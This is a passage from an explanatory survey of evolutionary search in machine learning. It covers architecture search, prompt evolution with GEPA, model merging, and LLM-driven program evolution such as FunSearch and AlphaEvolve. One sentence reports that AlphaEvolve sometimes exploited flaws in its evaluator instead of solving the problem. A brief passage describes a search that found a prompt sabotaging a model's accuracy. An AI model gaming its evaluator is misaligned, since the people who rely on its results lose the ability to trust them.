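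The algorithm keeps a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the architecture of the most accurate, changes one connection or one operation, and trains the child. It then removes the oldest network, whereas the usual method removes the least accurate network in the sample. Training is noisy, so under that method a network with one lucky score could keep being copied for the whole search. With the ageing rule, an architecture lasts only if its descendants score well when trained from scratch.

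Each network trained briefly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The search tested 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about a week, or nearly four GPU-hours per network. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best design and retrained it on ImageNet, a much larger set of images. The enlarged network classified 82.8% of images correctly, compared with 82.7% for a network of similar size found by reinforcement learning and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in their comparison. A larger version set a record of 83.9%. In five repeats of each method on CIFAR-10, evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but both ended with similar accuracy, and random search did worse than either.

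A year later, Li and Talwalkar argued in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that the field had not tested random search fairly. One leading paper had compared its method with a single random architecture, and another with only 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly the same computing budget as DARTS, a leading gradient-based method. In one version, they stopped training weak candidates early, which let them try more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. In another, they trained one large network containing every option, used its shared weights to score random architectures without training each one separately, and then trained only the most promising from scratch.

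| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline, 24 random architectures | 3.29 | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 9.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 10 |

Repeat runs of the shared-weights version averaged 2.92%, so DARTS was still slightly better. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent architecture search papers came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

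They did not run an evolutionary algorithm themselves. Their table includes an evolved network with an error of 2.55%, but the search that found it used a different space and took 3,150 GPU-days. Their results therefore don't contradict Real and colleagues' finding that evolution beats random search when both train the same number of networks. But random search came so close to DARTS that a clever search method can't gain much over it in a space like this.

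### Architecture search after the transformer

After transformers became the dominant architecture in language and then in much of vision, researchers used evolutionary search to improve them, but this work did not replace the basic design. David So and colleagues at Google evolved variants of the transformer in 2019 and again in 2021. In the second search, called Primer, they found that squaring the output of a common activation function made training more efficient. Nvidia later used this change in its Nemotron-4 language models.

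One reason is the computation required. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. Testing 20,000 such models, as Real and colleagues did with image classifiers, would take about eight times the computation used to train GPT-3. Searches on smaller models are feasible, but the best design for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

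Recent work mostly looks for models that need less memory or computation. STAR, which Liquid AI presented at a 2025 conference, evolves the choice and arrangement of layers in small language models. Some of its designs needed up to 90% less memory than a transformer to store the text processed so far. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron (2025) starts from a trained transformer, freezes part of it, and searches for the attention layers that can be replaced with a kind that needs less computation. This search doesn't use an evolutionary algorithm.

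### Learning rules and training settings

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and other Google researchers published in 2020, evolves the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate has three short programs: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one updates the memory using the correct answer. All three start empty. Mutation adds or removes an instruction, changes what an instruction operates on, or rewrites a whole program at random. The instructions are basic mathematical operations, such as addition, the sine function and matrix multiplication. Fitness is accuracy on small classification tasks, and one processor core can score thousands of candidates per second.

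The search rediscovered linear regression and then small neural networks trained by backpropagation. To distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, the best program also normalised its gradients, added noise to its inputs and averaged its weights over time, all of which were known techniques. It scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. This is impressive for a search that started with empty programs, but a two-layer network was a weak baseline for image recognition in 2020.

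Starting from a good algorithm proved more useful. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also at Google, began with AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and evolved its code. They simplified the result by hand into Lion, which needs less memory because it stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two. They reported that Lion reduced the computation needed to train some image models by up to fivefold. But in 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared several carefully tuned optimisers on language models and found that many claimed speedups had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. People had designed the fastest optimisers, and even their advantage over AdamW shrank to about 10% on models with 1.2 billion weights.

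Gradient-based methods have also partly replaced evolution in the search for learning rules. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a reinforcement learning rule in *Nature* that outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games. They represented the rule as a neural network and improved it mainly by gradient descent.

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, adjusts settings such as the learning rate while a group of networks trains in parallel. At intervals, each network in the worst fifth copies the weights and settings of one in the best fifth, then raises or lowers each setting by 20%. A learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008, and training continues from the copied weights. Each evaluation therefore takes only part of a training run, and the method produces a schedule of settings over the course of training.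 On a set of three-dimensional games, it raised scores from 93% to 106% of human performance.

Population-based training tends to favor short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score at once but slows its later progress, and a network that lowers its rate early will be copied over its rivals. In 2025 Waël Doulazmi and colleagues addressed this with sub-populations that undergo selection at different intervals, which gives slower strategies time to succeed. Population-based training remains most useful in reinforcement learning, where the best settings change during training. Training even ten copies of a large language model at once would usually cost too much.

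### Prompts

Changing a prompt is easy and requires no access to a model's weights. Two methods from 2023 apply the evolutionary loop to prompts almost directly. In EvoPrompt, by Qingyan Guo and colleagues, a language model combines two parent prompts into a child and then alters it. Promptbreeder, by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, evolves both the prompts and the instructions the language model follows to rewrite them. Its prompts reached 83.9% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for an earlier method of optimising prompts with a language model. In both methods, the language model receives little information about why a prompt failed.

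Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give it much more information. GEPA evolves the prompts of a scaffold, which may call a base model several times with a different prompt for each step. Its unit of cost is the rollout, one run of the scaffold on one problem. Each cycle works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool of earlier candidates and selects one of its prompts to change.
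2. It runs the parent on a few training problems and records the model's reasoning, the scores, and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new version scores better on the same problems, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual validation problems, rather than simply picking the candidate with the best average. Suppose there are four problems. Candidate A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, candidate B solves 1 and 2, and candidate C solves only 4. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every problem and better on one. It then picks a parent at random, weighting each remaining candidate by the number of problems on which it leads, so A has a 75% chance and C a 25% chance. C has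 the lowest average but can still be chosen because it solves a problem that A does not. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, with validation problems in place of the grid's cells.

With this rule, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points on four tasks using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Always choosing the best candidate raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1.

The resulting prompts contain practical advice specific to the task. In a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, the original instruction for the second search was one line long. The evolved prompt instructs the model to search for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

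Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which changes the model's weights, on six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
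| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, but only by about two of the test's 30 problems. The paper's best-known claim, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. But on that task GEPA gained less than two points and GRPO ended below the untuned model, so the ratio compares a small gain with a failed training run. Over the full runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts on average.

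The GRPO results also look weak. A gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts suggests something limited the training. Agrawal and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, but say updating all the model's weights gave a similar result. As in the Countdown experiments, GRPO's score may depend heavily on the implementation, so a better run could narrow the gap.

GEPA's advantage is most convincing on tasks whose rules are clear from a few examples, because one sentence in a prompt can then replace thousands of small weight updates. Its prompts can also transfer between models. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Crossover, which combines prompts from different lines of descent, was less reliable. It helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly but cut Qwen's average gain from 9.6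 points to 7.2.

The same search can also make a model worse. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded low scores, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt mostly just added trivia about honey and dolphins among the instructions, but with it the model usually printed the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

Developers can optimise both prompts and weights. In another 2025 paper, Noah Ziems and colleagues combined prompt optimisation with a form of GRPO and improved accuracy by 5% on average over prompt optimisation alone.

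### Merged models

Developers often fine-tune the same base model for different purposes, and the results can be blended without further training. If θ₀ is the base model's weights and θ₁ and θ₂ are those of two fine-tuned versions, a simple merge is

θ = θ₀ + a₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + a₂(θ₂ − θ₀).

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a version tuned for Japanese and 0.46 in one tuned for mathematics. Scaling the two changes by a₁ = 0.7 and a₂ = 0.6 gives a merged weight of 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.532. Practical methods also discard some of the changes so that the models interfere less with each other. People used to choose a₁ and a₂ by trial and error.

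In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used evolution instead. Their first method searches for the proportions with CMA-ES, which is suitable because there are at most a few hundred numbers to choose. Their second method keeps the weights fixed and evolves the path through the layers, so a token might pass through some layers of one model and then some of another. The search covers which layers to include or repeat and how to rescale the signal between them. Both methods evaluate a merged model by running it on a set of problems, without training it.

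"Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes" merged a Japanese model with two mathematics models, all descended from Mistral 7B. It used accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese as the fitness measure, and tested on another 250 held-out problems.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics model 1 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
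| Mathematics model 2 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merged model clearly beats its parents, but its mathematical ability was not new. Both mathematics models already solved about 80% of similar problems in English. The test also counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, which put the mathematics models at a disadvantage. The evolutionary search combined existing skills in mathematics and Japanese, using far less compute than training a model for both.

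Later methods need less compute and let the search vary more of the merging process. MERGE³, by Tommaso Mencattini and colleagues (2025), estimates a model's score from a small selection of problems, which cuts the compute needed for evaluation by a factor of 50 and lets the search run on a single consumer GPU. At Sakana AI, João Abrantes and colleagues (2025) also evolved the points at which to split models before recombining them. They used merging to evolve a classifier of handwritten digits from random weights, though this is a very easy task by modern standards. Merging is now ordinary engineering. Cohere, for example, built its Command A language model (2025) partly by averaging the weights of separately trained expert models.

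### What people had already decided

The ImageNet results give a rough idea of how much the search space matters. Real and colleagues list two earlier networks that other groups had evolved in different spaces, with accuracies of 72.1% and 79.7%. Their own network reached 82.8%, compared with 82.7% for reinforcement learning in the same space and 82.9% for a third method in a closely related one. The two earlier networks trailed these three by 3 to 11 points, while the three differed from each other by at most 0.2. The networks also differed in size and training, so the search space doesn't explain the whole gap. But Li and Talwalkar's table also shows little difference between search methods, since the best of just 24 random architectures came within about half a point of DARTS.

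AutoML-Zero left more of the design to the search. Real and colleagues estimated that, even for simple tasks, as few as one program in 10¹² might be any good. Random search is impractical when good programs are that rare, and evolution beat it by wider margins as the tasks became harder. Evolution therefore helped most where its final results were furthest from the state of the art. The researchers still chose to give the algorithms separate steps for predicting and learning, and supplied matrix operations that suit neural networks.

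Merging is at the other extreme, because every candidate is a blend of capable models that people have already trained. GEPA is harder to place because a prompt can be any text, but people design the scaffold and the evaluator's feedback, and a language model proposes the edits. The model's training narrows the search to plausible edits, much as a hand-designed search space narrows the search for architectures, but without ruling out unusual prompts in advance.

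## Evolving programs with language models

Random mutation suits a list of weights because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the score. It suits code less well. In the line `total = total + price`, replacing one character at random nearly always gives a syntax error or an undefined name. Changing `+` to `-` is one of the few replacements that still runs, but it gives the wrong total. Genetic programming's branch swaps avoid the syntax errors, but the programs they produce can still be useless.

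A language model makes a better mutation operator because it has learned from a great deal of working code and from what people write about code. It can usually infer a program's purpose from names and comments, and it can change several lines together so that they still fit. This largely meets Eiben and Smith's condition that similar candidates should have similar fitness. However, a random mutation takes microseconds, while a model's edit takes seconds and costs money, so the model's edits have to be much better than random ones to be worth it.

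### FunSearch

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. Their best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and counting wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

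The researchers wrote most of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the short function that assigns the priorities. The language model received earlier versions of the function and wrote a new one, which the evaluator scored by the size of the resulting cap set. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496.

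FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model. The team estimated that two million samples from an open model with 15 billion parameters would cost about $800 to $1,400 in rented computing for a related search, which led to larger cap sets in high dimensions. That is cheap for a mathematical discovery, but the evaluator had to be fast and the evolved function had to be short.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

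Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method from single functions to whole programs.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators in parallel |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
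| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, scores, instructions and background |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis called this the most surprising difference between them in a critical review, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). Stronger models and fuller prompts probably explain much of it. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve does better as the model improves.

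The AlphaEvolve paper's illustrative example is a program that trains an image classifier. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Special comments mark the code that AlphaEvolve may change, which here includes the network's design, the optimiser and the training settings. The `evaluate` function, which returns the scores, lies outside the marked code. The starting program must run but can be crude, with functions that just return constants.

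AlphaEvolve begins each cycle by drawing a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and averages 0.624 over its two scores. One other program classifies 79.6% correctly and averages 0.513.

AlphaEvolve then builds the prompt from a request to improve the code, the earlier program and the parent program with their scores, and rules for formatting the edit. The user can add equations or whole papers. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model write some of the instructions, and it evolves these in a separate database.

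The prompt goes to one of two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the faster one and supplied most of the ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. In the example, the model notes that the network has only three blocks of layers. It proposes six, and a different optimiser:

```
-  return optax.adam(learning_rate)
+  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

Each edit quotes the exact code it replaces, so AlphaEvolve can apply it automatically. Both suggestions are ordinary engineering advice, but random mutation would be very unlikely to produce either, let alone both at once.

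The published example ends with the edit, so the numbers in the rest of this cycle are invented. The child first goes through a short test on a little data, which catches programs that crash or learn nothing. If it does well enough, it moves on to harder tests. If the full test takes 100 compute-hours and a one-hour test eliminates 80% of children, this cascade tests 1,000 children in 21,000 compute-hours instead of 100,000. However, the short test may also eliminate networks that learn slowly but would end up ahead.

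Suppose the child passes every stage and classifies 88% of images correctly. AlphaEvolve stores it in the database with its scores and output. The database combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid, so unusual programs can survive despite lower scores. In a later cycle, the child may become a parent or appear in the prompt for a very different program. The model can then use an idea from the child. This replaces the cutting and splicing of traditional crossover. Many cycles run at the same time, so one slow evaluation does not hold up the rest.

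### Programs that search

An evolved program can generate the answer instead of being the answer itself. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) illustrates this approach with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of four edges. A traditional search adds and removes edges, and each step takes very little compute. A search over programs that build graphs can try only a tiny fraction as many candidates, but it avoids many dead ends because many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while most mediocre ones don't.

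When the best construction has no short description, a search that uses little compute per construction has the advantage. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used what they call search mode, in which each candidate is itself a search program. The program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its fitness is the quality of the best construction it finds. This way, one slow call to a language model can start a search through millions of constructions.

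Early in a run, the programs that score well tend to make large changes to the construction, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final construction often comes from a chain of several programs, none of which could have found it alone. It is easy to check even though the chain may be hard to understand. In this mode, much of the improvement that people credit to evolution comes from ordinary numerical search inside the candidate programs.

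### The 48 multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though his method uses more additions. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Treating each 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks therefore gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, which is true only under certain conditions. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already reached 47 in 2022. For ordinary numbers, Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 also takes 48. It uses the identity

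x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so each takes two multiplications of the first kind, for a total of 32. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the row, and the products y₁y₂ only on the column. The four rows and four columns need two of these products each, which adds 16 multiplications and brings the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

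These older methods rely on x₂y₂ being equal to y₂x₂, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, they therefore can't be applied to blocks and repeated at each level to multiply large matrices. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which take six levels of 4×4 blocks, AlphaEvolve's method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs.

The search combined evolution with gradient descent. A method with 48 multiplications consists of 2,304 coefficients that must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based solver and improved it over 15 mutations. It added random noise, changed the optimiser, and introduced a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator then rounded the coefficients to get an exact method. The evaluator scored each solver by the fewest multiplications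 it reached and by the share of random starts that reached that number. The share gave the search something to improve before any solver had set a record. The solvers improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. The number of multiplications fell from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one, but stayed at 23 for 3×3 matrices.

Davis doubted that the 4×4 result had much value. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so a method for real matrices that needs complex numbers along the way could take up to 144 real multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon removed this problem by converting AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients, which works in any number system that allows division by 2. The paper also mentions an earlier announcement of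 a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first even under the stricter conditions.

The practical value still looks small once additions are counted. The best version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 7n^2.792 operations for n-by-n matrices, while the best variant of Strassen's method takes about 5n^2.807. The new method therefore needs fewer operations only when n is above roughly 7 billion, and no computer could store a matrix that large.

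### The kissing number record

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, and the best proven upper limit is 868. Mikhail Ganzhinov, then a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, found an arrangement of 592 spheres (HIIT, *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*), and in May 2025 AlphaEvolve reached 593.

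The number of spheres makes a poor fitness score, because an arrangement of 593 spheres is either valid or not, and most are not. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives a smoother score, based on a suggestion from the AlphaEvolve work. The number of spheres is fixed in advance, and the score adds up their overlaps:

C = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − d),

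where d is the distance between the centres of two spheres of radius 1. A valid arrangement has C = 0. In the plane, seven evenly spaced circles around a central one overlap their neighbours by about 0.26 each, so C is about 1.85. Moving the circles changes C gradually, which tells a search whether it is getting closer, although seven circles can never reach zero.

AlphaEvolve's record lasted less than a year. In April 2026, AI agents on a public platform beat it with an arrangement of 604 spheres, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026). The platform lets agents from different users submit solutions, read each other's notes and build on earlier results. On 8 April one agent submitted an arrangement with tiny overlaps. Others reduced the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, then removed it completely by rounding the coordinates to whole numbers, which gave them a valid solution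 by 11 April. The operators had to upgrade their evaluator overnight because ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough to check the results.

The platform resembles an evolutionary algorithm with a shared archive, but no fixed rule chooses the parents. The record was still 604 in late September 2026, when *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported new records in 19 other dimensions. The system used in that paper was also an autonomous research agent rather than a fixed evolutionary loop.

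Davis had already questioned how much the 593-sphere arrangement mattered. It added one sphere to a record that was 276 short of the proven limit, and he found Ganzhinov's analysis of symmetries more interesting mathematically and more likely to lead somewhere. The later improvement of 11 spheres supports his doubts, because it shows that other searches could find a much better arrangement than AlphaEvolve's.

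### From 50 problems to 67

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The matches are hard to interpret because some of those constructions are probably the best possible. The improvements vary greatly in size. AlphaEvolve packed hexagons into a larger hexagon with a side of 3.942 instead of 4.000, a gain of about 1.5%. On Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

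At first the team published details only of the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record. Davis asked for details of the other problems, and for the computing and human effort behind each result. Georgiev and colleagues supplied much of this in November 2025, in a study of 67 problems that included failures and problems they had tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, so the researchers could try far more problems than if they had designed a method for each one.

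Some records cost very little to set. On one inequality about functions, the cheapest approach used a small model and beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but each call cost 15 to 30 times less. On a harder problem, the small model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Using only the strongest models was sometimes worse than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

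The most interesting results came from what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, where a program has to work for every size of a problem and not just one. For example, a finite-field Kakeya set is a set of points in a grid, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, that contains a line in every direction. The aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

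p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, enough for a line in each of 31 directions. Earlier work had already established the first two terms, so the improvement was only in the small remainder. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a version that a computer could check. In four dimensions, AlphaProof couldn't handle the proof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

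A related problem shows how much the search can depend on hints from its users. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a grid that contains, for every point in the grid, a line through that point (except possibly the point itself). In two dimensions, for certain grids with q² points, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5 of them. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that q^1.5 was possible, without saying how. Its results improved immediately, and it eventually found several constructions that left out about that many points. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's own construction was too complicated to analyse, but the researchers got an idea from it for a simpler and better one.

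On some problems, AlphaEvolve did not match the published results. It did best when a smooth score showed whether a candidate was getting closer to a solution, and sometimes struggled without one. Tao wrote in a blog post that it also struggled with the number-theoretic structure in a problem about estimating primes, even with expert hints. It sometimes exploited flaws in an evaluator instead of solving the problem. Users with expertise in a problem consistently got better results than those without it.

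Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long. They consider it unsuited to problems that need a genuinely new idea. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because they used 2025 models and mostly chose problems that already had a numerical score.

### Open versions

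Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. By then, researchers had been using open versions for a year.

The first was OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement. It follows AlphaEvolve's general design and works with models from different companies. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used it to fill grids with as many ones as possible, and zeros elsewhere, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their crossings. The paper found an 11×21 grid with 116 ones, which matches an upper limit that others had already proved and is therefore the maximum. It settled two other sizes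 in the same way and found lower bounds for another 41. Each case cost less than $30.

Bhan and colleagues also tested seven sizes for which the maximum was already known, and OpenEvolve reached it in only four. Some of the 41 new bounds are therefore probably too low, but they are useful as the first explicit bounds for those sizes. Two of the seven best programs did little more than print a finished grid, so the search had evolved the answer rather than a method for finding it.

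Runs of the open systems are often much smaller than AlphaEvolve's. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems. A typical run of 100 iterations produced about 100 programs, using 134 language model calls and about 2.2 million tokens.

ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, is designed to find good programs with fewer evaluations. It compares new programs with earlier ones and rejects near-copies before testing them. It also learns during the run which language models produce the most useful edits. It found a slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square than AlphaEvolve did, after testing only about 150 programs.

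*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) added more control over when to refine a program and when to try something new. To refine a program, CodeEvolve shows it to the language model along with several of its ancestors, so the model can see which changes have already been made. It chooses which program to refine with a probability inversely proportional to the program's rank, so with four programs, the best has a 48% chance of being chosen and the worst 12%. When progress stalls, CodeEvolve chooses more of its programs at random and has a language model rewrite the prompt.

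CodeEvolve found the best solution of the three on six of nine problems when it, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve used the same language models and evaluation budgets. This is a fairer test than its comparison with AlphaEvolve, where it matched or beat the reported results on five of the nine. But nine problems are a small sample, seven of them involve packing shapes or spacing points, and CodeEvolve's own developers ran the comparison. CodeEvolve also beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on two circle-packing problems with an open 30-billion-weight model, at about a tenth of the cost of using closed models. AlphaEvolve remained clearly ahead on the inequalities about functions.

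### Training the model during the search

In all of these systems, the base model can learn from earlier programs only through the few that fit in each prompt. Two newer systems also update the model's weights with reinforcement learning, using the scores of its programs as the reward.

ThetaEvolve, which Yiping Wang and colleagues published in November 2025, trains a single small model during the search. With an open 8-billion-weight model, it set new records on circle packing and on one of the inequalities from the AlphaEvolve paper. Across two models and four problems, it did better with training than without. The trained models also improved faster on problems they had not trained on, so they had learned something about improving programs in general.

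TTT-Discover, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (January 2026), uses a form of reinforcement learning that gives much more weight to the highest scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but in discovery only the best result counts. A model that scores 0.4 on 99 attempts and 1.0 on the last is therefore more useful than one that scores 0.5 every time, even though its average is lower. With an open model of about 120 billion weights, and for a few hundred dollars per problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876, a much larger improvement than AlphaEvolve had made.

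Both systems need access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest models. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so if evaluation takes little computation, a search that trains once on every token it generates could instead make about four times as many attempts with a fixed model. A fair comparison would give the fixed model those extra attempts.

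## How much of the gain comes from the evolutionary part

Program evolution as a whole also needs a fair comparison. When a system like AlphaEvolve sets a record, the result could be due to the base model, the people who stated the problem, the number of attempts, or the evolutionary part, which is selection with inheritance.

The base model, the problem statement, the number of attempts and the evolutionary part each need their own experiment. To measure what the base model contributes, you swap the model and keep the search, problem statement and budget the same. To measure the effect of the problem statement, you keep the model and search the same and change the form of the candidates, the scoring or the hints in the prompt. To measure the effect of the number of attempts, you give the model the same prompt N times and see how the best score grows with N. The evolutionary part is whatever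 a full search achieves beyond independent sampling with the same model, problem statement and budget. Comparing the full search with one that builds on earlier programs but picks them at random would also separate the effect of inheritance from that of selection.

Inheritance should matter most when a good solution needs several improvements that build on each other. Suppose it needs four, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. A single attempt gets all four right with probability (1/20)⁴, so independent sampling needs about 160,000 attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 20 attempts per step, or 80 in total. If the solution needs only one improvement, both methods need 20. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the evaluator rewards each step separately.)

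### AlphaEvolve's own ablations

In ablations on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, Novikov and colleagues removed one component at a time, and the full system did better than every reduced version. One version sent the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing parents from the database. Others removed the background information from the prompt, stopped evolving the instructions, or used only the smaller model. For matrix multiplication, another version could change only the loss function (the error that the numerical solver minimises).

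AlphaEvolve did worse without its database of earlier programs, which suggests that evolution helps. But the version without the database is a weak form of sampling, because the model had to edit a crude starting program each time and might have done better writing a solver from scratch. The experiment also can't show whether AlphaEvolve's islands and grid matter, or whether any way of reusing earlier programs would work as well.

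### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two much simpler methods on nine of the AlphaEvolve problems. Independent sampling gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling produces 20 programs, adds a random three of those that ran successfully to the prompt along with their scores, and then produces 20 more. It starts over after ten generations. Neither method uses scores to choose parent programs.

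The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's code was not public. Each method had a budget of $20 in model fees per problem, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve, and all used similar prompts with little domain knowledge. The AlphaEvolve results come from Novikov and colleagues, whose budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

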